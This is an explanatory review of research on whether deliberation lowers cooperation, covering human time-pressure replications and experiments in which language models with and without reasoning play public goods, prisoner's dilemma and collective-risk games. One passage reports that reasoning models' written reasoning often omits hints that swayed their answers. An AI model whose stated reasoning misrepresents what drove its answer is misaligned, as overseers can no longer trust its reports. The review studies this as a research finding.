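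The largest test, by Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated Study 7 in 21 laboratories across 12 countries, with 3,596 participants. Rand supplied the original materials and advised on the procedure, and each laboratory registered its plans in advance. Participants received $4 or a local equivalent and used a slider to choose how much to give. The screen showed a timer, which the original study did not have.

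| Difference in giving, time pressure minus forced delay (percentage points) | Original Study 7 | 21 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.37 |
| Only people who kept to the time limit | 15.31 | 10.37 |
| Only people new to such games | – | −2.19 |
| Only people who understood the payoffs | – | −0.64 |
| All three restrictions together | – | 12.34 |

With everyone included, the confidence interval ran from −2.60 to 1.86. Results varied between laboratories about as much as expected by chance, so there is little sign that the effect existed in some places and not in others. The effect was no larger among newcomers, which undermines the experience explanation. It was also not significantly larger among more trusting people or in laboratories whose participants were more trusting.

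The dispute depends on how many participants broke the timing rules, shown in the second row of the table. In the time-pressure group, 65.9 per cent missed the deadline, while only 7.5 per cent of the other group answered too soon. Excluding everyone who broke the rules therefore removes most of the first group but few people from the second.

Excluding people who don't follow the timing instructions can create a false effect. Suppose that a third of people are naturally quick and give 70 per cent, the other two thirds are slow and give 55 per cent, and the instructions don't change what anyone gives. Random assignment puts the same mixture into both groups, so each gives 60 per cent on average. But only the quick people meet a 10-second deadline, while nearly everyone told to wait 10 seconds does so. After the exclusions, the time-pressure group contains only quick people, who give 70 per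 cent, and the other group still averages 60, so the analysis wrongly shows that time pressure raises giving by 10 points.

The Copenhagen results show how much the exclusions can matter. The 107 people under time pressure gave 53.5 per cent on average, less than the 61 per cent given by the 109 who had to wait. But the 42 who met the deadline gave 73.3 per cent, so the 65 who missed it gave about 41 per cent. Leaving out those who broke the time limits turned the time-pressure group's deficit of 7.5 points into a lead of 13.3.

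Including everyone also has a drawback, because if many people ignore an instruction, the comparison understates its effect on those who follow it. Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, conceded that the results were ambiguous and estimated how large a true effect could be consistent with them. If time pressure affected only the 34.1 per cent who met the deadline, the upper end of the confidence interval, 1.86, corresponds to a true effect on them of 1.86 / 0.341, or about 5.5 points.

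That is probably too charitable, because the people who missed the deadline were still in a hurry. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, people under time pressure took 11 to 16 seconds on average, while those told to wait took 22 to 34. If quick decisions are more generous, those who missed the deadline should have shown some of the effect.

Rand suggested that the timers, which were his own idea, might have backfired. People could still answer after the clock reached zero, but seeing it run out might have confused or annoyed them, or started them deliberating. If this made latecomers less generous, it could have cancelled out a real effect among those who answered in time. Bouwmeester and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but point out that nobody has shown it. The timer would have to have pushed latecomers further towards selfishness than people who were told to stop and think.

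Rand also looked for signs of selection in the data. The laboratories had measured participants' trust, experience, understanding and other traits, and adjusting for these left the effect among compliers at 11.8 points, so differences in those traits could not explain it. But the measured traits did not include how quickly someone tends to decide, which is the trait most likely to matter. Rand also found that the exclusions tended to increase the effect more in laboratories where the effect among all participants was larger (a correlation of 0.36), as one would expect if the exclusions were uncovering a real effect. But Rand devised both analyses after seeing the results, and the correlation, based on 21 laboratories, fell just short of significance.

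Another replication failed in 2018, when Camerer and colleagues repeated a set of social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. FORRT's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that the effect was still not statistically significant after they pooled the data from both stages of collection.

### Is time pressure the wrong test?

Besides setting deadlines, experimenters can make people rely on intuition by occupying their minds with another task, telling them to trust their gut, or giving them writing exercises like those used in 2012. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 studies that used these methods, with 17,647 participants.

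The analysis separated two kinds of game. In *pure cooperation*, defecting always earns more, as in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In *strategic cooperation*, cooperating can earn more if others reciprocate, as when the same players meet repeatedly. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts that intuition will raise cooperation only in pure cooperation games, since reflection gives people no reason to stop cooperating when it earns them more. Rand found this pattern, and tests for publication bias gave no sign that missing negative results explained it.

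For time pressure alone, however, the meta-analysis matched the results from the 21 laboratories. The effect was 4.3 points among people who kept to the time limit, but only 1.3 among all participants. Participants complied much better with the other methods, and the effects of those methods remained when Rand included everyone.

The results of the time-pressure studies also differed by who ran them. Rand's group ran 15 of the 27 studies, and unaffiliated researchers ran the other 12. Rand reports a significant effect across the group's studies, even with all participants included. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018) reports that none of the 12 independent studies found a positive effect. There may be innocent reasons for this, such as different participants or slightly different instructions, but an effect found only by the group that discovered it needs independent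 confirmation.

Isler and colleagues tried to solve the problem of participants missing the deadline. They let 935 people in Britain practise with the response slider before reading about the game, and warned them that they would earn nothing more from the game if they broke the time limit. About 90 per cent of the hurried group and 93 per cent of those told to wait kept to their time limits, so it hardly mattered whether the analysis included the rest.

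Time pressure raised giving by 7.4 points when the instructions were like those used in 2012, but made no difference when people read a longer explanation of the kind economists usually give. In a third version, people could try out contributions on an on-screen calculator, and those under time pressure gave 4.8 points more, which was not statistically significant. Isler and colleagues had expected the long explanation to make everyone reflect, and left that version out when they pooled the other two. The pooled effect was 6.1 points, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 11.5.

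This is the best evidence from outside Rand's group that hurrying people can make them more generous. But the pooled estimate is imprecise, and the effect is fragile, since it disappears when the experimenter explains the payoffs at greater length. The longer explanation didn't help people understand the game. Only 32 per cent of its readers correctly said which contributions were best for themselves and for the group, compared with 43 per cent of readers of the short one. Among readers of the short explanation, time pressure had a significant effect only on those who answered correctly. That fits the theory, since people who wrongly believe that giving earns them more have no reason to turn selfish when they think it over.

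A later meta-analysis, published by Kvarven and colleagues in 2020, raised a different objection to the overall evidence. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (Costa, Arantes and Keating, 2022) reports its finding that the overall effect of intuition came from experiments that explicitly told people to rely on their emotions. Besides stopping people from reflecting, such an instruction may draw attention to sympathy or guilt, or hint at what the experimenter hopes to see. Rand replied that the effect in one-shot games remained significant without these experiments.

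Some ways of limiting reflection appear to make people less cooperative. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* combined severe time pressure with earlier tasks that tired people's self-control, and found more selfish choices. The researchers suggested that cooperation might rise and then fall as people think more, because they need a moment to see that an odd laboratory game resembles a familiar situation and longer to see that it differs. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* also found less cooperation among people who did another mental task while they played.

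The inverted U could reconcile some of the conflicting findings, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If a little time pressure raises cooperation and a lot lowers it, almost any result can fit the hypothesis unless researchers say in advance where the peak lies.

### Differences between people

An average effect near zero could also hide opposite effects in different people. Reflection may make a habitually generous person notice the cost of giving and a habitually selfish person notice what others lose. In 2020, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani found no average effect of time pressure in public goods games, but they found some indication that its effect depended on how much people cared about others' payoffs and how they felt about not knowing what others would do.

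Pancotto and Righi found in 2021 that among people who reasoned strategically in a guessing game, the more reflective were less generous, while among everyone else the more reflective were more generous. They measured reflectiveness with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and generosity with a separate choice between ways of dividing money.

In *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026), D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues asked whether a habit of seeing things from other people's point of view might explain such differences. They had 652 people in Venice choose one of three ways to divide 96 points among four group members. The most selfish option gave the chooser 30 points and the two poorest members 9 and 6. The most equal option gave the chooser 24 points and the two poorest members 18 and 12. Choosing the most equal option instead of the most selfish one cost the chooser 18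 euro cents.

On average, how long people took to choose was unrelated to what they chose. But among people who scored high on a perspective-taking questionnaire, those who took longer chose slightly more selfishly. Among low scorers, those who took longer chose less selfishly, though this relationship was not significant. The researchers interpret this to mean that people who readily imagine others' situations see immediately how a selfish choice would affect other people, and spend any extra time thinking about what they themselves stand to lose.

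The evidence for this is still thin. Response times were available for only 525 people and covered only the final page, after participants had studied the options. They were also not part of the analysis plan that the researchers registered before looking at the data. Performance on the reasoning puzzles, which was in the plan, showed no such pattern. Sympathy for others, a different side of empathy, altered the relationship in the opposite direction. The total was always 96 points, so the experiment measured sharing rather than cooperation, in which giving increases the group's total.

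### How much of the claim survives

Hurrying people in a one-shot game probably changes what they give by no more than about six percentage points on average, and perhaps not at all. That is far less than the 15 points that first drew attention to the idea. Telling people to trust their feelings has stronger effects, but it's hard to tell whether intuition or suggestion causes them.

Evidence other than the time-pressure experiments suggests that people carry habits from one situation into another. Cone and Rand cite a study in which whether people first played long or short repeated games affected how they behaved in one-shot games afterwards, but only if they tended to rely on rules of thumb. Someone could therefore accept that daily life teaches people to cooperate while doubting that ten more seconds of thought makes them less cooperative.

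People still give a lot after reflection, so "selfish on reflection" is misleading even if reflection does make them less cooperative. In Isler and colleagues' experiment, people who had to stop and think still gave more than half their money. Across the 21 laboratories, people told to wait gave an average of 50 to 80 per cent of the maximum. Confusion about the payoffs doesn't fully explain this, because the averages still ranged from 44 to 85 per cent among those who answered the questions about payoffs correctly.

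## Do AI models cooperate less when they reason more?

Time limits don't reliably stop people from thinking, since many people miss the deadline. With a language model, experimenters can ask for an answer immediately or after a set number of reasoning steps. Li and Shirado did this in a 2025 paper whose title borrows the phrase "spontaneous giving and calculated greed" from Rand's 2012 paper. Reasoning was associated with less cooperation in all five model families they tested. In later experiments, reasoning sharply lowered cooperation in some models and games but made little difference in others. It may raise cooperation when cooperating is advantageous.

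### Asking GPT-4o to think first

Li and Shirado's first experiment used the public goods game described earlier, in which each of four players either keeps 100 points or puts them into a pool that doubles. When GPT-4o answered straight away, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write five or six reasoning steps before choosing, cooperation fell by roughly 60 per cent. Requiring more steps didn't restore it, and with 15 steps GPT-4o contributed in 33 of 100 trials.

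They also tested *reflection*, in which the model sees its first answer again and can revise it. Reflection reduced cooperation by 57.7 per cent, to about 40 trials in 100.

Some of the drop could be noise. When a model cooperates 96 per cent of the time, almost anything that makes its answers more erratic will lower the rate. But a model choosing at random would cooperate about half the time, and would very rarely cooperate in as few as 33 of 100 trials. The reflection result is closer to what random answers could produce. The order of the options could also have affected the results, because Option A was always the cooperative one. Li and Shirado recommend randomising the order in future work.

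Writing out its reasoning may also change what a model aims for, as well as how carefully it works out the payoffs. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o clarified its objective, considered the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, compared the two, and finally allowed for uncertainty while maximising its own interest. The prompt had not told it to maximise its own points. The model introduced that objective in its reasoning and kept its points as a result. If it had aimed to maximise the group's total, the same comparison would have favoured contributing.

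This is a single example, and a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what determined its answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites an experiment in which hints swayed reasoning models' answers, but the models mentioned those hints less than half the time.

### Models with and without reasoning

The second experiment compared ten models in pairs, one with built-in reasoning and one without, over 100 trials of each of six games. Three of the games measured cooperation: the public goods game, the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the dictator game, the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. In the prisoner's dilemma, it either keeps 100 points or gives them to its partner, who receives double.

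| Model pair (without → with reasoning) | Dictator game: average points given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation in 100 trials | Public goods game: cooperation in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
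| Qwen3-30B → with extended thinking | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |

Cooperation is lower with more reasoning in all 15 comparisons, and the difference is statistically significant in all but one (DeepSeek in the prisoner's dilemma). Averaged over the five pairs, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma falls from 79 to 23 per cent.

However, the size of the effect varies widely, and a model's family can matter more than whether it reasons. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 96 of 100 with reasoning. This gap of 93 percentage points is larger than the one between GPT-4o and o1, and it runs in the opposite direction to the one Li and Shirado emphasise, because the model that reasoned cooperated more.

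DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half its points in the dictator game, so it wasn't simply stingy. It may have reasoned in its visible answers, since the prompt did not forbid this. Li and Shirado acknowledge that models not designed for reasoning sometimes do so. They classified models by how they were designed, so some models in the "without reasoning" group may have reasoned.

The pairs also differ in how well they isolate the effect of reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 that December. Li and Shirado assume that models released so close together share much of their training, but o1 also had extra training in how to reason. That training could have changed how it plays, apart from any reasoning it does during the game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B avoid this problem because each was tested with reasoning switched on and off. Yet in the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning lowered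 Claude's cooperation by only 4 points and Qwen's by 100.

Without such a switch, researchers can easily credit reasoning with a difference that has another cause. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* compares Qwen2.5-7B, chosen for its reasoning ability, with Llama3-8B, chosen as the more intuitive model. Qwen drifted into free-riding, while Llama cooperated. But different companies trained the two models on different data, so something other than reasoning could explain the result.

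Li and Shirado's other three games measured whether a model would give up points to penalise unfair behaviour. In one, a model that had given its partner 50 points and received nothing could give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. Reasoning reduced this punishment in all five pairs of models. In another, the model saw one player take points from a third and could punish the taker on the same terms. GPT-4o punished in 98 trials and o1 in 59, but DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished every time, slightly more often than their counterparts without reasoning. These two models also demanded larger offers in the third game, the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing.

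"Calculated greed" therefore describes DeepSeek-R1 poorly. Like a purely selfish player, it never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game. But it always gave up points to punish someone who had wronged a stranger, which a purely selfish player would not do.

Later comparisons found much smaller effects. In April 2026, Affonso published results from ten cooperation games, most lasting ten rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without extended thinking and 39.3 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 36.6 per cent of the time, somewhat more than DeepSeek-V3 at 31.0 per cent.

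At least two things could explain the difference. In a repeated game, models can respond to what their partner has just done, which may affect cooperation more than how long they think. The ordinary models in Affonso's experiment also wrote visible text while deciding, so extended thinking may have added to reasoning they were already doing.

### What o1 does to a group

A model that free-rides might still do better in the long run. To test this, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in every possible mixture, and had each group play ten rounds of the public goods game. They ran each mixture 100 times.

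All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals appear to leave out the 100 points that each player receives at the start of every round. A group whose members all contribute gains 400 points per round from the doubling, or 4,000 over ten rounds. The totals therefore correspond to contribution rates of about 98 per cent for GPT-4o and 19 per cent for o1, which fits the cooperation rates that Li and Shirado report. With the 4,000 starting points included, the GPT-4o groups would have ended with 7,932 points and the o1 groups with 4,740. The GPT-4o groups would then have had about two thirds more points than the o1 groups, rather than about five times as many.

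In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, at least in the early rounds. The payoffs show how this happens. GPT-4o starts by contributing about 95 per cent of the time and o1 about 20 per cent, a difference of 75 percentage points. Suppose that an o1 agent replaces one member of an all-GPT-4o group. In the first round, the effects on average earnings are:

| | Change in points |
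|---|---|
| The o1 agent, compared with the GPT-4o agent it replaced | +37.5 |
| Each of the three other members | −37.5 |
| The whole group | −75 |

The newcomer gains because it keeps 75 more points on average, while its share of the pool falls by only half that amount. But GPT-4o agents contributed less over time when they played with o1, and their contributions fell faster in groups with more o1 agents. The o1 agents contributed slightly more when they played with GPT-4o, but not enough to make up for this. In groups with two of each, cooperation began at 57.5 per cent and settled below 50 per cent. As the two models' behaviour converged, o1 lost its advantage and ended up worse off than the members of all-GPT-4o groups.

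This shows how much damage a frequent free-rider can do, though the damage doesn't depend on whether the free-rider reasons. DeepSeek-V3 contributed about as rarely as o1 in the one-shot game, and might have harmed a group in the same way. GPT-4o's response resembles conditional cooperation in people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also saw a reasoning model, o1-mini, drift from cooperation into free-riding, even though groups in their game could punish and reward their members.

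### Does reasoning make models follow the payoffs?

Reasoning might make models better at working out which choice earns them more, without making them more selfish. They would then seem greedy in a one-shot dilemma, where defecting earns more, but generous in a game where cooperating does.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) provides the broadest evidence for this reading. It compared three older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2). Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma presented as an investment game. If both players chose the green project, they got 5 points each, and if both chose blue, they got 3 each. If they chose differently, the one who chose blue got 7 and the other got 2.

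The partners were scripts, though the prompt described them as people. Generous partners rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. Extortionate partners cooperated just often enough to keep the model cooperating while scoring higher than the model. Before the game, the prompt described the partner's reputation as cooperative, competitive or unknown. After each round, the model received a picture of the partner's face, which could suggest, for example, joy at having cooperated or regret at having missed a chance to exploit the model.

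The newer models did not cooperate less overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56.7 per cent of rounds, compared with 56.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 54.4 per cent, compared with 42.9 for GPT-4o. The newer models cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. The faces no longer had a significant overall effect on the models' choices, but they still changed what the models expected their partners to do.

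De Melo and colleagues conclude that reasoning models rely more on the partner's strategy. Their figures for individual models support this only for Google's models. The table shows partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the variation in cooperation that the partner's strategy explains, after setting aside variation due to the other factors.

| Developer | Older model | Newer reasoning model |
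|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Google | 0.318 | 0.863 |
| OpenAI | 0.717 | 0.685 |

The result was clearer in a second game, the *harmony game*, where cooperating always earns more, so there is no dilemma. A player who chooses green (cooperates) gets 8 points if the partner also chooses green and 7 if the partner chooses blue. A player who chooses blue (defects) gets 7 or 3 in the same cases. The older models still cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. Many of their explanations were about matching the partner, and GPT-4o sometimes called defection "safer", which is never true in this game. The newer models cooperated in every round, whatever the partner did.

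If reasoning simply made models unwilling to help, they should not have become more cooperative here. But it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reasoning during the game. When de Melo and colleagues turned the newer models' thinking effort down to the minimum, the models still cooperated in every condition, apart from one lapse by Claude Sonnet 4.6 after its partner had defected four times in a row. Their ability to cooperate may come mainly from training. Being a reasoning model is also not enough to ensure full cooperation. Two of the six open models in the study had "Thinking" in their names, and none of the six cooperated fully in the harmony game.

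Better evidence on reasoning itself comes from changing the effort setting of one model and leaving everything else alone. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) did this with Gemini, in prisoner's dilemmas where the model received information about how similar the other player was to itself. Similarity matters because a similar player will probably make the same choice. Take the payoffs given earlier, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If the other player is certain to copy one's choice, cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting. If the other player chooses independently, cooperating earns 1 point less, as in the ordinary game. With probability *s* of being copied, the expected gain from cooperating is:

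$$s \cdot 1 + (1 - s) \cdot (-1) = 2s - 1$$

Cooperation therefore gives the higher payoff when *s* is above 50 per cent. At the highest of four effort settings, Gemini always defected when similarity was below 50 per cent and always cooperated when it was above. It chose the option with the higher payoff in both cases, which it would not have done if reasoning had merely made it less cooperative.

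Other experiments don't fit this account. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then reversed the payoffs, so that the model should have switched to defecting. Its defection rate rose from 0 to 70 per cent without a reasoning step, but rose to only 35 per cent with one. The model's reasoning showed that it had mistaken the new game for the familiar one and misread some of the payoffs to match.

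Reasoning can also lead models into a worse outcome even when they understand the game. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of open models play one another for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round, and told them to maximise their long-term rewards. Cooperation can earn far more than mutual defection in a game that long. When Llama-3.3-70B could see the last 80 rounds, it cooperated 100 per cent of the time if it answered directly, but 6.9 per cent of the time if it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models focused on past defections when they reasoned, which made retaliation easier to justify.

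That comparison comes from the game in which reasoning reduced Llama's cooperation the most. In the other three games, Llama cooperated essentially all the time, even when it reasoned over the same amount of history. The drops of 77 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 65 points for Gemma-3-12B also come from each model's worst game. These results show how much reasoning can reduce cooperation, but they are little evidence of its typical effect.

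The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than the amount. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences from a public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation in that game rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent. Cooperation also rose in two games that were not part of the training, from 35 to 100 per cent in a trust game and from 17 to 96 per cent in another dilemma. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the final choice, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have simply learned to cooperate, though it probably did not just memorise an answer, because it also cooperated in games whose options had different names.

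The payoffs also don't explain some differences between reasoning models. In the final round of de Melo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, when defecting was safe, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with them. Their play in the harmony game shows that both could work out the payoffs, so they must differ in how they act on them. Similar differences between developers' models appear in many other games.

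### Is this what happens in people?

Asking a model to reason is like making a person wait before answering. In both cases, the experimenter decides who deliberates, and random assignment keeps naturally quick decision-makers from ending up mostly in one group.

The human experiments lost much of this advantage when researchers excluded the many people who had missed the deadline. This is much less of a problem with models. When GPT-4o occasionally wrote the wrong number of steps, Li and Shirado asked again until it wrote the right number. Discarding those answers could introduce a similar bias, but not a large one if there were few of them.

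Comparing GPT-4o with o1 has no such protection, and is more like Rand's first, correlational comparison of quick and slow deciders. De Melo and colleagues' comparison is an even weaker test of reasoning's effect, because their newer models also differ from the older ones in size, training data and safety training. In the main experiment, they also asked only the newer models to explain each choice, which is itself a way of making a model reason. They acknowledge most of these problems and recommend switching extended thinking on and off in a single model, preferably with several levels in between.

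Giving a model a larger reasoning budget is not quite like giving people more time. Users can set the budget, but it only caps how much the model writes. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the budget did not alter how closely models' effort on different problems matched people's. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* therefore measures how much reasoning the models actually produced. It tests whether longer reasoning reduces cognitive biases, as it should if it works like careful human thought, and the results are evidence against that similarity.

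Quick answers also have different origins in people and in GPT-4o. The habits in Rand's theory come from a lifetime of dealing with other people, which GPT-4o hasn't had. Its first answer comes from patterns in text and from training that rewards helpful, agreeable responses, which might favour generosity for different reasons. Li and Shirado caution that AI need not follow human patterns, and point out that a model could equally have been greedy at first and generous after thinking.

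Rand's prediction is also about one-shot games, whereas Li and Shirado's prompt left it uncertain whether the players would interact again, so a careful reasoner had some reason to cooperate. That makes the drop in cooperation more striking, but the theory doesn't predict it.

Li and Shirado write that their results "mirror" human behaviour, but acknowledge that the human evidence is mixed. The results resemble human behaviour only in direction, because the effect is much larger in the models. In people, the effect of time pressure is probably no more than about six percentage points, and the largest replication found none. In GPT-4o, 15 reasoning steps lowered cooperation by 63 points, and in Qwen3-30B, extended thinking eliminated cooperation. People who stop to think still give about half their money or more, while four of the five reasoning models in Li and Shirado's public goods game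 gave 20 per cent of the time or less.

Experiments on models can't help settle the dispute about people either. Li and Shirado suggest that models offer the experimental control that human studies lack, but that control only improves the evidence about models. A model could cooperate less when it reasons more even if people don't, because its training data include many explanations of why defecting is the rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma, and asking it to reason may prompt it to reproduce one.

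The difference in cooperation between models that reason before answering and models that don't may also be disappearing. Tewolde and colleagues found in 2026 that recent models usually defect in one-shot dilemmas even with reasoning switched off. They suspect that developers train ordinary models on other models' reasoning. If so, ordinary models could have learned to defect without first reasoning through the dilemma.

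## Do AI agents respond to the stakes, or follow a fixed habit?

If developers can train a model to defect without reasoning its way to that choice, models from different developers should play the same games differently, and they do. In a study reported in April 2026, Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85 in coordination games, so the uncooperative ones weren't simply bad at games.

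A model's cooperation rate doesn't show why it cooperates. A model that cooperates 70 per cent of the time may be responding to the stakes in each situation, or it may have a habit that happens to suit most of them. The difference shows when the payoffs change or a partner behaves unusually.

### Developers and generations

Which company built a model was a better predictor of how often it cooperated than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time. But OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8, so knowing that a model came from OpenAI or Google doesn't help much in predicting how it will play.

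Cooperation fell across OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 in GPT-5 Mini, but rose across Google's, from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 in Gemini 3 Flash. A company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get an agent that defects nearly twice as often, with defection rising from about 50 to 94 per cent. That is a big change if the company expected the new version to behave like the old one, though Affonso is mistaken in warning that the agent would defect 33 times as often.

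These trends are more reliable than the headline range. Sixteen mostly smaller models, including all six just named, played one another as well as fixed scripts. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only scripts, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. A model that returns cooperation will look more cooperative when its partners cooperate, so the difference in opponents may explain some of the gap between Anthropic's small models (about 40 per cent) and its larger ones (about 70 per cent).

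### Three ways to play the last round

Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play. Three patterns emerged in the ten-round games:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Before the last round | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | declines gradually | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | above 54% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7% | below 2.7% | below 2.7% |

None of the three matches the 10 to 20 per cent typical of people in the last round. With the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Affonso used, an agent playing ten rounds against a tit-for-tat script earns 30 points if it always cooperates, 32 if it defects only in the last round, and 14 if it always defects.

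Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is the profitable one, and it suggests that the model cooperates as long as its partner can retaliate. GPT-5 Nano seems to treat every round as the only one. It cooperated 2.1 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 1.0 per cent after its partner defected, so its partner's behaviour made almost no difference. Against tit-for-tat, this habit would earn it less than half of what it could have earned.

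Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that it values cooperation for its own sake, because it keeps cooperating when defection can't be punished and writes about fairness as it does so. But the model also cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after a partner cooperated and only 4.5 per cent after a partner defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. If those rates also hold in round ten, and a share *s* of its partners cooperated in round nine, its last-round cooperation should be:

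$$0.928\,s + 0.045\,(1-s)$$

This equals 56.9 per cent when *s* is about 59 per cent, a plausible figure for a mixture of friendly and hostile scripts. Claude may therefore be copying its partner's last move, even in the final round. If so, Claude responds to its partner but not to the end of the game, while Gemini 3 Pro responds to both.

### A game in which the risk varies

A more direct test changes how much cooperation is worth and keeps the rest of the game the same. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this with the *collective-risk game*, which Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to study how groups deal with the threat of climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then sees what the others contributed. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, the players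 keep what they have left. If it falls short, there is a probability *p* that all six lose what they have left. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

Whether the target is worth reaching depends on *p*. Units paid beyond 120 buy nothing, and neither do units paid into a pool that falls short. The group's best choice must therefore be either to pay exactly 120 or to pay nothing at all. Paying 120 leaves an average of 20 units per player for certain. Paying nothing leaves each player with 40 units if the savings survive, or 40(1 − *p*) on average. Reaching the target is better when:

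$$20 > 40\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At a 10 per cent risk, members of a group that contributes nothing keep an average of 36 units each, which is 16 more than they would keep by reaching the target. At a 90 per cent risk, they keep an average of 4 units each, which is 16 fewer than they would keep by reaching it.

Individual players' incentives change at the same point. When the risk is below one half, the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to pay. Above one half, paying equal shares is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other five to pay 20 each does better by paying the last 20 needed to reach the target than by gambling on the lottery. High risk turns the game partly into a coordination problem, but players are still tempted to free-ride because whoever pays less than the rest of their group always ends up with more on average.

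People respond to the risk. Huynh and colleagues report that in the 2008 experiment, half of the groups reached the target at 90 per cent risk and none did at 10 per cent. Each player had 40 euros at stake. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* explains that a successful group's contributions also paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate, but this extra reason to contribute wasn't enough when the risk was low.

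### What the models paid

Huynh and colleagues tested five models that a company might run in large numbers. Each model played in groups of six copies, with ten games at each of 11 risk levels. The table gives the average number of units an agent paid, out of 40.

| | No risk | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk | Games reaching the target, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | – |
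| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100% |

Four of the models paid about an equal share whenever there was any risk, and Grok 4.20 paid far more. A very cautious player might have a reason to pay an equal share at 10 per cent risk, since 20 units for certain could seem better than a one-in-ten chance of ending with nothing. At zero risk, players keep their savings whether or not the pool reaches 120, so paying makes the payer poorer and helps nobody. Neither caution nor generosity can explain paying in that case, but every model except GPT-5.6 Luna did. GPT-5.6 Luna distinguished no risk from some risk, but it behaved much the same at 10 per cent risk as at 90 per cent.

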